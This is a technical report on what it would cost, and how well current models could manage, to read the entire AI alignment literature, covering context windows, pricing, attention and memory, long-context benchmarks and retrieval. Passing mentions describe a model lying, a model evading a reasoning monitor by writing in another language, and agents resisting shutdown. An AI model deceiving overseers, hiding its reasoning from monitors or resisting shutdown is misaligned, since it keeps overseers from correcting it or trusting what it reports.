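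Removing weak papers would currently reduce the total only modestly. If the arXiv search is representative, about 73% of the papers date from 2025 and 2026. If a third of those contribute nothing, removing them would lower the middle estimate for papers from 120 to about 91 million tokens and the broad literature from 262 to about 233 million. But if the share of such papers keeps rising, the token count could double while useful research grows much less.

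## The total compared with context windows, memory and price

The largest AI companies sell models with context windows of about a million tokens, and a few smaller companies offer or claim windows of four to ten million. The comparison uses totals of 100 million tokens, which is towards the low end of the range for the core literature, and 250 million, which is close to the middle estimate for the broad literature.

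### Windows and prices in December 2026

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Input price per million tokens | Windows for 100 / 250 million | Input cost of a full pass, 100 / 250 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | $8.00 | 100 / 250 | $800 / $2,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.05 million | $8.00 | 96 / 239 | $800 / $2,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 million | $3.00 | 100 / 250 | $300 / $750 |
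| Savant | 4 million | $0.10 | 25 / 63 | $10 / $25 |
| Protea | 10 million, claimed | Free access | 10 / 25 | – |
| Fern | 10 million, claimed | Not yet on sale | 10 / 25 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M (open weights) | 1 million | User's own hardware | 100 / 250 | – |

The prices for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Savant come from their makers, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence*. The technology site TecAdmin (2026) gives the context windows of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon's context window and price come from NDTV Profit, which cites Google's model card for the window.

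The ten-million-token windows are harder to confirm. Mirendil, a startup that builds AI research tools, announced in November that its model Fern holds up to 10 million tokens (Mirendil, 2026), but EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) listed access as "coming soon". Protea, by the startup Refiant AI, has been open to users since July, according to TechCabal's *Refiant AI launches 10 million-token large language model* (2026). Refiant also claims to have an internal prototype that processes 100 million tokens, which could hold the smaller test total in one window, but the company was still exploring how to benchmark it. These claims call for caution because another startup, Magic.dev, raised about €430 million in 2024 on comparable promises, without an independent audit or results at the promised scale, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme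 avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*.

The major companies' context windows have barely grown in almost three years. Google gave selected users a million-token window in February 2024, and Anthropic followed in August 2025, as Willison recorded at the time. Their newest models still have windows of about a million tokens. The literature has kept growing, so it fills more windows each year.

### The cost of a full pass

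The costs in the table cover input only. On the four models with a listed price, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. If T is the length of the literature in millions of tokens, p is the input price per million, and f is the amount of output as a fraction of the input, a full pass costs:

cost = T × p × (1 + 5f)

Writing 50 tokens of notes for every 1,000 tokens read (f = 0.05) adds 25% to the cost of reading alone. Reading 100 million tokens with notes costs $1,000 with Fable 5.2 and $375 with Neon. For 250 million tokens, the cost is $2,500 with Fable 5.2 and about $940 with Neon.

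The output includes any reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Fable 5.2 always reasons, and users can't turn this off, according to TecAdmin. In 2025 Willison sent a 202,680-token request to a free preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 1,859 tokens of reasoning and a 10,460-token answer. The reasoning made up about 15% of the output.

Batch processing, which returns answers later, halves the price, so the input cost for Fable 5.2 falls to $400 and $1,000. OpenAI also discounts eligible requests by 30% if they can wait two hours and by 40% if they can wait eight.

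Small models are much cheaper. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts under 100,000 tokens, according to TecAdmin. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same price for short prompts to GPT-6 Luna. Either model could read 100 million tokens for $10, the same as Savant. But Haiku would need more than 1,000 calls to stay at that price, and far fewer documents would fit in each context window.

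Long prompts can cost more per token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the input price for prompts over 272,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's November price list has no separate rate for long prompts, but Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's price as $8 per million tokens for inputs under 272,000 tokens. If the surcharge still applies, filling the window on every call would raise the input cost for 100 million tokens from $800 to $1,600. Splitting the text into about 370 shorter prompts would avoid the surcharge. Anthropic ended its surcharge in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows*.

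The context window must also hold the answer. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra to 922,000 input tokens, its window of 1.05 million minus the maximum output of 128,000. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limit, reading 100 million tokens would take 109 calls instead of 96.

The tokenizer makes a larger difference. The table uses the same number of tokens for every model, but if the 100 million were counted with OpenAI's tokenizer, the current Claude tokenizer would turn the same documents into about 140 million. The pass with Fable 5.2 would then cost $1,120, or $2,800 for the larger total. Neon's cost would hardly change.

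Prices also change quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced an input price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, and Anthropic made the same cut between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. But Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon ended on November 30, which raised the input cost of a 100-million-token pass from $200 to $400.

Speed isn't much of an obstacle. OpenAI allowed between one million and 40 million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the customer's tier. At those rates, 100 million tokens take between two and a half minutes and an hour and 40 minutes. Batch processing is less convenient for customers on the lowest tier, who could queue only 3 million tokens at once and would have to submit the literature in 34 portions.

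Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Some alignment papers discuss dangers in those fields. If one of them set off the safeguards, a weaker model might also read everything else in that context window. Someone doing a full pass through the literature should record which model answered each call.

### Why attention limits the window

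Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that use a step called attention to combine information from different tokens. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It then scores each token's query against the keys of all earlier tokens. The higher the score, the more of the earlier token's value the model adds to what it stores about the current one. In "The monitor flagged the model because it had lied", a high score between "it" and "model" helps the system identify which one lied.

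A text of n tokens takes about n²/2 of these comparisons in each layer of the model, so doubling the text quadruples the work (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*). A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per layer, and a text of a million tokens takes about 500 billion.

Reading 100 million tokens in a single window would take 10,000 times as much attention work as reading one million, while reading them in 100 separate windows of one million tokens each would take only 100 times as much. The single window therefore needs about 100 times the attention work of the separate windows. For 250 million tokens, it needs about 250 times as much.

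Subquadratic puts ordinary ("dense") attention over 4 million tokens at 1,157 quadrillion operations per layer. A text of 100 million tokens is 25 times as long and takes 625 times as many operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about eight days for each layer, or 500 days for a model with 60 layers. A thousand such chips working perfectly in parallel could finish in half a day, so the calculation is possible, but it would be a very expensive way to read the text once.

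### The memory for keys and values

Memory grows only in proportion to length, but it can still run out before computing power does. A model that writes an answer needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every new token, so it stores them instead of computing them again. The memory they take up is:

M = 2 × L × H × d × b × n

L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (the separate sets of keys and values in each layer), d the length of each key or value, b the number of bytes used to store each number, and n the number of tokens. The formula includes a 2 because the model stores both keys and values.

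A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads, a dimension of 128 per head and 2 bytes per number would store 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes of keys and values for each token, or about 246 GB per million tokens. The whole literature would take 24.6 terabytes at 100 million tokens and 61.4 terabytes at 250 million. With 200 GB of memory per chip, the keys and values alone would need 123 or 308 chips. For the smaller total, the text itself is only 400 MB at about four bytes per token, so the keys and values take about 61,000 times as much space.

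Many models reduce this memory use by sharing one set of keys and values among several queries. If the example model had 64 key-value heads instead of 8, a million tokens would take almost 2 terabytes. Using one byte per number instead of two halves the memory but loses some precision.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, an open-weight model that people can run on their own hardware, needs at least 320 GB of graphics memory for a million tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter version needs 120 GB, according to Willison. At two bytes each, the larger model's 14 billion weights take up only about 28 GB, so most of the 320 GB is for handling the long input. Both models date from January 2025 and are far weaker than current ones.

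A desktop computer can still process the whole literature in smaller pieces. One developer whom Willison cites ran a compressed copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on a Mac with an M2 Ultra chip, and it processed 120,000 tokens in 350 seconds. At that speed, 100 million tokens would take about three and a half days, and 250 million would take about eight and a half.

Software can also drop most of a text without warning. Willison sent about 63,000 tokens of code to the smaller Qwen model through Ollama, a program for running models locally. The model described only the last file, because Ollama had cut the input to its default limit of 2,048 tokens, dropping about 97% of the text. Anyone making a full pass can check for this by comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the software reports.

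### What sparse attention changes

Sparse attention reduces computation by skipping most of the comparisons between tokens. The simplest versions use a fixed pattern, such as comparing each token only with its neighbours. A fixed pattern can miss the link between a definition at the start of a paper and a claim 50,000 tokens later that depends on it.

Other versions use the tokens' content to choose which ones to compare. In DeepSeek's method, an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to a small subset of them. But the indexer has to score every query against every key (SoylentNews, 2026), so its work still grows with the square of the input length.

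Subquadratic reports that the computation for both selection and attention in its method grows in proportion to length. According to its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Savant needs 23 times fewer operations per attention layer than dense attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times fewer at 4 million, and it starts answering a 4-million-token prompt after 45 seconds. If the same growth continued to 100 million tokens, the imaginary chip that needed 500 days for dense attention in a 60-layer model would need 50 minutes with this method.

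The selection may leave out something important. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) states that this earlier model used only 0.13% of the relationships between tokens. Ignoring the rest does no harm if they are irrelevant. The right passage is easy to select when a question names the fact it asks for, but links between pieces of research are often less obvious. An old post on agents that resist shutdown might contain an argument against a new training method but use none of the same terms. The model would have to select that passage before it could work out why it matters.

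The independent evidence for Subquadratic's method covers inputs much shorter than the literature. Clubic reported that the auditing company Appen confirmed the earlier model's attention step was 56 times faster than a standard dense method at a million tokens, but tested nothing longer than 2 million tokens. Will Depue, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said the public evidence did not yet show that the company had solved quadratic attention. Subquadratic offered a 12-million-token window when it launched in May, but Savant's window is 4 million tokens. Subquadratic's chief executive told Dotson that customers need time to get used to such long inputs before the company expands the window.

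Sparse attention also does little to reduce memory use. If the model can select any earlier token, it has to store the keys and values for all of them. In the 60-layer example, a window of 4 million tokens would still take almost a terabyte.

### The cost of pairwise reading

Reading the whole literature one context window at a time puts few pairs of documents in the same window. If the literature fills N windows and the documents are in random order, the probability that two given documents share a window is about 1/N. Suppose 10,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each fill 100 windows. They form about 50 million pairs, of which only 495,000, or 1%, share a window. Sorting the documents by subject would put more of the useful pairs together, but it would also separate documents with unexpected connections.

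Pairwise reading with half-window blocks covers them all. The literature makes 2N blocks, and a call for every pair of blocks takes N × (2N − 1) windows, or slightly less than 2N². With N = 100, this is the 19,900 windows worked out at the start. The input costs are:

| Model | Windows for 100 million tokens | Cost | Windows for 250 million tokens | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 19,900 | $159,200 | 124,750 | $998,000 |
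| Gemini 4 Neon | 19,900 | $59,700 | 124,750 | $374,250 |
| Savant | 1,225 | $490 | 7,750 | $3,100 |

Savant's low price explains only part of the difference. The cost of pairwise reading is roughly 2T²p/W, where W is the window size in millions of tokens, so a window four times as large also cuts the cost to about a quarter. Savant would take about 15 hours to read its 1,225 windows one after another at 45 seconds each, not counting the time to write answers. Fable 5.2's tokenizer produces 140 million tokens instead of 100 million, which raises the number of windows to 39,060 and the cost to about $312,000.

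Smaller blocks can reduce the number of windows. Seven blocks, A to G, each a third of a window long, form 21 pairs. Seven windows cover all of these pairs if they hold ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF. For 100 million tokens, the same method takes about 15,000 windows instead of 19,900, which lowers the cost with Fable 5.2 to about $120,000. Even smaller blocks bring the number closer to N², or 10,000 windows. It can't go lower, because the whole literature contains about N² times as many pairs of tokens as a single window does.

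Reading every set of three documents together costs far more. If each block of text fills a third of a window, 100 million tokens take about 4.5 million windows of a million tokens each, or $36 million with Fable 5.2. With Savant, it takes 67,525 windows and costs about $27,000.

### What prompt caching saves

Much of this work is reading the same text again. Prompt caching lets a company keep the keys and values from the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. The model then processes only the text that follows.

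Reuse is possible because a token's keys and values depend only on the tokens before it. If someone changes a word near the beginning, the model has to process everything after it again. The fixed texts therefore belong at the start of the prompt and the question at the end. This order can also improve the answers. Anthropic's 2024 advice, quoted by Willison, was to put long documents first because a question at the end could raise answer quality by up to 30% in tests.

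Suppose a researcher has 100 questions about a selection of 250,000 tokens of alignment papers. If GPT-6.2 Astra rereads the selection for each question, that costs $2.00 per question, or $200 in all. OpenAI also offers to store a text, and charges $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $20 per million for 12 hours, plus $0.40 per million each time the model reuses it. Storing the selection for 12 hours costs $5.00, and the other 99 questions cost $0.10 each, so the total is $14.90 plus the cost of the questions and answers. Storage for 30 minutes is cheaper than rereading from the second question, and storage for 12 hours from the third.

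Caching can also make it affordable to ask repeated questions about the whole literature. Once the company has stored 100 million tokens in separate pieces, reusing all of them costs $40 per question with GPT-6.2 Astra, $20 with Fable 5.2, $15 with Neon and $1 with Savant. For 250 million tokens, the prices are two and a half times as high. Storing 100 million tokens for 12 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra costs $2,000, so 20 questions within that time would cost $2,760 in total instead of $16,000. The model would still answer each question separately for every piece, and someone would have to combine the hundreds of partial answers.

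The storage charge reflects the memory that the keys and values take up. Willison noted that Google charged $4.50 per million tokens per hour when it introduced caching in 2024. At that rate, keeping 100 million tokens cached would have cost $450 an hour.

For pairwise reading, caching works best if the stored part fills most of the window. A researcher could divide 100 million tokens into 125 parts of 800,000, store each part in turn, and add the text that comes after it 200,000 tokens at a time. This takes 31,000 calls with Fable 5.2. Each call costs $0.16 for the stored text and $1.60 for the new text, which comes to about $54,600 for all the calls. Storing the parts adds about $1,000 if Anthropic charges what OpenAI does for 30 minutes of storage. Pairwise reading would then cost about a third of the original $159,200, provided that all the calls for each part finish before the stored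 copy expires.

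## How well models use very long inputs

A model can have a text in its context window and still overlook a passage, or find two passages and fail to connect them. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes long inputs from long contexts. The input is all the material that comes with a task, and the context is the material in the window at one time. The paper defines a long context as one of about 256,000 tokens or more. The alignment literature is a long input however it is arranged, and how much a model gets from reading all of it depends on how well it uses the text in each window.

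Researchers test how well models use very long inputs with four main kinds of task. From easiest to hardest, these are finding one planted fact, telling similar passages apart, following links across the text, and combining evidence from all of it.

### Finding one planted fact

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. For example, it might have to say where the spare key is after reading several hundred pages of business essays with "The spare key to the Oslo office is in the blue cabinet" somewhere in the middle. Charts of the results often went viral, as nrehiew recalls in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, but models soon did so well that the test stopped being a good measure of ability.

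The question and the hidden sentence both contain the words "spare key", so an ordinary word search would also find the answer. *SCOUT* (2026) argues that near-perfect scores on such tests create the illusion that models have mastered long inputs.

The test is still useful for checking new designs. As nrehiew points out, a model trained only on 4,000-token texts probably can't retrieve information from every part of a million-token window, even if it accepts the input. Fern, Mirendil's model with a claimed window of 10 million tokens, has a published score of 100% for finding single facts at that length. It can apparently retrieve information from its whole window, but the score is weak evidence of what else it can do at that length.

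### Telling similar passages apart

RULER, a 2024 benchmark, can hide several facts in a text, some of them decoys. A text might contain "The code for the red door is 5821", "The code for the green door is 9034" and dozens of similar sentences, when the question asks only for the green door's code. "Multi-hop" questions need more than one step. If one sentence says Ana's code is the same as Ben's and another gives Ben's code, the model needs both to find Ana's.

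At 10 million tokens, only a tenth of a 100-million-token literature, Fern's published RULER scores are 90% for picking one fact out of many and 45% for multi-hop questions. If each step of a multi-hop question were as easy as one of those lookups, Fern would answer 81% of two-step questions correctly, and its score would fall to 45% only at seven or eight steps. Connecting facts therefore seems to be harder for Fern than finding them. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for leading models, meaning their scores are too close to perfect to improve much, but that evidently isn't true at 10 million tokens.

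MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, uses a long conversation in which a user makes nearly the same request several times. In a version with eight requests like this, the user might ask for a poem about otters eight times, among many other requests, and then ask the model to repeat the sixth poem. All eight poems fit the description, so the model has to track their order.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100.0% on its eight-needle version for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for inputs of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%, so the drop between the two ranges shrank from about 18 points to about four. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long inputs. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, reported the best score from any effort setting, and gave no results for Claude or Gemini.

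### Following links across the text

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, fills the window with a network of nodes that have meaningless codes as names. A tiny version could consist of five links:

a3 → f1, a3 → 9c, f1 → 07, 9c → 07, 9c → e2

Some questions ask for a node's parents, the nodes that link to it. For example, the parents of 07 are f1 and 9c. Other questions ask for a breadth-first search (BFS), which here means finding all nodes a given number of steps from a starting node. The nodes two steps from a3 are 07 and e2. The model can find parents by looking for a single code, but a breadth-first search requires a new lookup for every node it reaches. If it misses 9c in the first step, it won't find e2 in the second.

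The score, called F1, penalizes both missing and extra nodes:

F1 = 2 × correct nodes returned / (nodes returned + nodes in the right answer)

If the right answer has ten nodes and the model returns nine, of which eight are correct, the score is 16/19, or 84%. Anthropic published these scores in June 2026:

| Model | BFS, 256K tokens | BFS, 1M tokens | Parents, 256K tokens | Parents, 1M tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
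| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% | 99.96% | 97.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7% | 74.3% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% | 90.1% | 58.5% |

Mythos 5 scores about two points lower on parents at a million tokens than at 256,000, and 12 points lower on breadth-first search. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain because its scores come from OpenAI, and Anthropic changed the test slightly for its own models. Anthropic gives full credit for an empty answer when no node is correct, and clarifies that the model should return only nodes at exactly the requested distance. Customers can't repeat the million-token test through Anthropic's public service because the problems exceed its million-token limit.

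NDTV Profit reports Google's score of 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon on GraphWalks between 256,000 and a million tokens, but does not specify the type of question. For Mythos Preview, hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists 80.0% on breadth-first search over the same range, which is exactly the average of the model's two breadth-first search scores in the table. Averaged the same way, Mythos 5 scores 85.3% on breadth-first search and 98.7% on parents questions. Neon is therefore about ten points ahead of Mythos 5 if its score is for breadth-first search, and more than three points behind if it is for parents questions.

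### Combining evidence from the whole input

In the hardest tests, no single passage or chain of passages contains the answer. *Oolong* (2025) has a part called Oolong-synth that joins many small classification tasks into one long document and asks about the whole. The document might contain 2,000 customer messages, and the question might be whether complaints outnumber compliments. The model has to classify the messages and keep count, so small errors add up. A model that classifies each message correctly 99% of the time gets 100 in a row right only 37% of the time.

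Scores on Oolong-synth fall steeply with length:

| Model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 56.8% | 25.1% |
| o3 | 86.8% | 63.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% |

A good result on a short text doesn't predict a good result on a long one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second at 8,000 tokens and last at 128,000, while Claude Sonnet 4 goes from last to second. Oolong-real, which uses real conversations, has less relevant information per page, but scores on it also fall as inputs get longer. Gemini 3 Pro drops from 64.7% at 55,000 tokens to 54.1% at 175,000, and GPT-5 drops from 58.7% to 36.5%.

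All five models in the table are at least about a year old, and current ones probably do better. But in October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* still described Oolong-synth as a benchmark that leading models had not saturated. The longest text in the table also fills only about an eighth of a common context window.

Independent tests of newer models are encouraging at moderate lengths. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* uses document sets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its 100 questions require reasoning across several documents because no document states the answer directly. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 69.3% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Kimi K3 now leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The benchmark has changed version since 2025, so the improvement is approximate. With 100 questions, the differences among the top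 three are too small to matter.

Results are much worse when an answer has to be complete. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models answer questions about long, fragmented medical records like those insurance reviewers read. An answer passes if it is complete and no claim in it contradicts the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%.

Models fail this test in different ways. GPT-6.2 Sol avoids contradicting the record in 98.9% of its answers, but at most 41.7% pass, so more than half are accurate but incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives complete answers most often, 64.8% of the time, but passes only 41.7% of the time, so more than a third of its complete answers contradict the record at least once. For a review of alignment research, omissions may be the worse problem, because readers can check the claims they see but won't notice a missing objection.

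Some companies have moved to other kinds of tests. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 contains only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy it can run. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%, in sessions that used up to a million tokens. The benchmark table for Claude Fable 5.2 has no test specifically for long inputs. ProgramBench is closer to how customers use the models, but it is a poor guide to how well they can read a literature, because much of the context window fills with the agent's own work and the agent can find mistakes by running the program, which a reader of theoretical papers can't do to check an interpretation.

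### Context rot and what newer models have changed

In 2025, researchers began to use "context rot" to mean the decline in models' performance as inputs get longer. Chroma, a database company, popularized the term with a report that used simple tasks to isolate the effect of length. Chroma ran needle tests in which the hidden sentence matched the question in meaning but not in wording, and it varied the surrounding text. It also asked models to copy out a series of repeated words. Performance on these tasks fell as inputs grew.

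NoLiMa, another 2025 benchmark, also removed the words shared by the question and the text. If the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

Newer models have greatly reduced the problem for tasks with explicit links. In the April 2026 results that hugobowne lists, Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on the breadth-first searches, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for GPT-5.4. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on MRCR at up to a million tokens. A reader who relies on 2025 findings would therefore underestimate what current models can find in a full window.

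The decline persists on harder tasks, although the evidence comes mostly from models that companies have since replaced. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 11 models on documents at different lengths and found an average drop of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. The drop was largest on questions that required combining information across documents, where Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 60.7%.

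The same study included questions about people and things that did not appear in the documents. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 invented an answer to nearly three quarters of these questions. A researcher who asks which paper refuted an idea might likewise get a confident answer even if no paper refuted it.

Models also struggle more with long inputs when the task is harder. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did fairly well on the basic tasks, but performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder. Most runs limited output to 16,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of room to reason. Still, a model that scores well on one task at a given length can do poorly on another task at the same length.

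Alex Whedon, Subquadratic's chief executive, told Dotson that the companies it works with usually use between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even when their model accepts a million. This suggests that many customers don't trust a full context window. Whedon added that supplying much more information can improve their applications, but Subquadratic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a model with a very long window.

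### Would these results carry over to alignment writing?

No published test seems to measure how well models use a very long collection of alignment writing. The closest independent test is probably AA-LCR, because in one of its scenarios models must combine policy positions from government consultations. People responding to a consultation argue for different conclusions, as people do in alignment debates. But these document sets are at most a tenth as long as a common context window, and everyone responding to a consultation usually answers the same questions.

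Alignment writing differs from most test material in three ways that matter here. The first is that authors use the same term to mean different things, whereas a node in the GraphWalks test always has the same code. One author may use "alignment" for a system that tries to do what its operator wants, and another for a system whose actions are good for humanity as a whole. A model that treats these two uses as one can find every relevant passage and still report a contradiction that doesn't exist.

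Links between texts are also often unstated. *SCOUT* cites two benchmarks that suggest such links are hard for models to follow. On ∞Bench, accuracy drops sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information is implicit. Models also fail at LooGLE-v2 questions that require them to combine evidence from across a document.

Finally, an author may withdraw an old post's main claim in a comment or a later interview but leave the post online unchanged. LongMemEval, a test of memory for conversations that Chroma used in its report, includes facts that a speaker later updates. If a user mentions living in Paris and later mentions moving to Rome, the model should say that the user lives in Rome. A new address completely replaces the old one, but an author may withdraw only half of an argument, and other researchers may go on defending all of it.

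These differences suggest that test scores overstate how well a model would use the alignment literature. But tests are harder in one respect, because they usually include each fact only once, and a model that overlooks it will fail the question. Important alignment ideas appear in dozens of papers, posts and summaries, so a model that overlooks one explanation will probably find another. It is more likely to miss a good objection that appears only once, in an obscure comment.

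A more direct test would be easy to build. Researchers could collect 100 claims that authors withdrew or revised too recently for the model to have learned of the change in training. They would place each original and its correction in a million tokens of other alignment writing and ask for the author's current view, then repeat the questions with only the two relevant texts in the input. If a model answered 90 questions correctly with the short input and 60 with the long one, length and irrelevant material would explain the difference. If it answered 60 correctly both times, the arguments themselves would be the difficulty, and a shorter input wouldn't help.

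### Understanding research and judging it

A model could understand every paper in its window and still be unable to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic observed something like this when teams of biologists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the passages of Anthropic's report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was "highly capable of supporting literature review" but poor at judging how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. It also cited papers only superficially related to the problem and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work.

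*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment about AI safety research. A model chooses the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs, and the researchers compare its choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. Since people also disagree about which proposals are good, even an excellent judge might not get close to 100%.

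In November 2026, Sarah Wang ran the test again in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and one scored below it. Newer models had become much better at finding and connecting information in long inputs, but that evidently doesn't make them good at judging research.

However, the results don't show that judgment has got worse. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the best model in the original test may have been only slightly better than chance. The difference between that model and the newer ones could also be luck. The gap between 60% and the human estimate of 77% is harder to attribute to luck.

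*TASTE* doesn't test whether reading more would help. A model might choose badly because it lacks relevant information, such as the failure of a similar idea in 2023, in which case the right papers could improve its choice. Or it might have that information but give too much weight to a confident style or an impressive method, and then more reading would change little. Running the test with and without related papers in the context window would help distinguish these explanations, but detecting a modest improvement would take several hundred pairs.

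## Reading in parts, summaries and retrieval

A model can still process a literature larger than its context window in parts, as summaries, or by retrieving a few documents at a time. Each method drops most of the text at some point. The most important difference is whether that happens before or after the model receives the question.

### Reading in parts and merging notes

In the most direct method, the model reads everything in parts, takes notes on each part, and combines the notes into an answer in a final call. At 50 tokens of notes for every 1,000 tokens read, 100 million tokens produce 5 million tokens of notes, which don't fit into one context window either. A second round at the same rate reduces them to 250,000 tokens, which leaves about 38 tokens, or roughly one sentence, for a 15,000-token paper.

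The model can also keep a single set of notes and rewrite it after every part. This lets it connect a new paper with earlier ones, but the notes on the first of 100 parts go through 99 rewrites. Developers call this kind of summarizing compaction, and *You don't need long context* describes a task where it must fail. An agent collects the results of more and more coin tosses and then has to report a particular one, but no summary of fixed length can hold them all. The paper proposes storing the full record outside the context window and letting the agent search it. For a literature, that means keeping the original texts and linking every note to its source.

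If the model is given the question before the pass, it can take notes on that question alone and lose much less information. But every new question needs a new pass, which costs about $1,000 for 100 million tokens with Fable 5.2.

An experiment on the EA Forum suggests what a model produces when it reads a lot of text without a specific question. Brooks gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one million tokens of high-quality forum content and asked for a portrait of the community's collective mind. The report describes moral concern widening from farmed animals to shrimp and soil nematodes, and lasting anxiety about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. These themes recur in so many posts that a model could overlook hundreds and still find them. The report doesn't trace its claims about them to individual posts, so it would be of little use to someone trying to find a particular argument. Brooks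 also produced a summary for each month of 2025, and the January summary names individual posts and disputes, probably because it covers much less material.

### A short record for every document

A list of records also shortens every text in advance, but it keeps the documents separate. The model reads the list, picks the documents that could help answer the question, and opens the originals. The database of papers that Claude read works this way.

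Records of 250 tokens each for 4,000 papers fill a window of one million tokens, leaving no room for the papers themselves. At 100 tokens each, the records take up 400,000 tokens, and the model can open about 40 papers of 15,000 tokens in the remaining space. For 8,000 papers, the middle estimate, even the shorter records would take up 800,000 tokens. A program could then group the papers by subject and have the model choose a few groups first, but the model would miss a paper placed in the wrong group.

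Reading a million tokens of records with Fable 5.2 costs $8, or about $0.20 per question once the records are cached. The low price makes reading records one of the most practical ways to show a model something about every document.

The weakness is that whoever writes the records has to guess what later readers will need. Suppose a paper on deception mentions in an appendix that a monitoring method failed when the model wrote its reasoning in another language. A 100-token record would describe the main experiment and leave this out, so a researcher working on monitoring would have no reason to open the paper.

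### Searching by embedding

Embedding search chooses passages after it receives a question. A model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers like those the 2022 dataset's classifier used. The search program also turns the question into an embedding and returns the passages with the closest embeddings.

StampyAI's chatbot uses this method on the alignment dataset. It splits the articles into pieces of fixed size, stores their embeddings in a database, and gives a language model the pieces closest to the user's question. The model writes an answer with links to the original articles, at one of three levels of difficulty. The links help users catch errors in the answer, but they can't show which relevant articles the search missed.

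A retrieval limit of 200,000 tokens is 0.2% of a literature of 100 million tokens. That is enough for 400 passages of 500 tokens or about 13 complete papers of 15,000 tokens. Retrieving passages covers more documents, but a passage can contain a claim without the qualification that appears ten pages later.

*ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often search returns the papers a researcher needs. For 207 recent computer science papers, 184 lead authors marked which earlier papers had advanced their project or could have advanced it. A search system then received the research question as it stood before the project's main findings and had to find the marked papers among about 190,000. The best embedding models placed 39% of them in the top 20 results for a project's central question, and 51% for narrower questions about one subfield.

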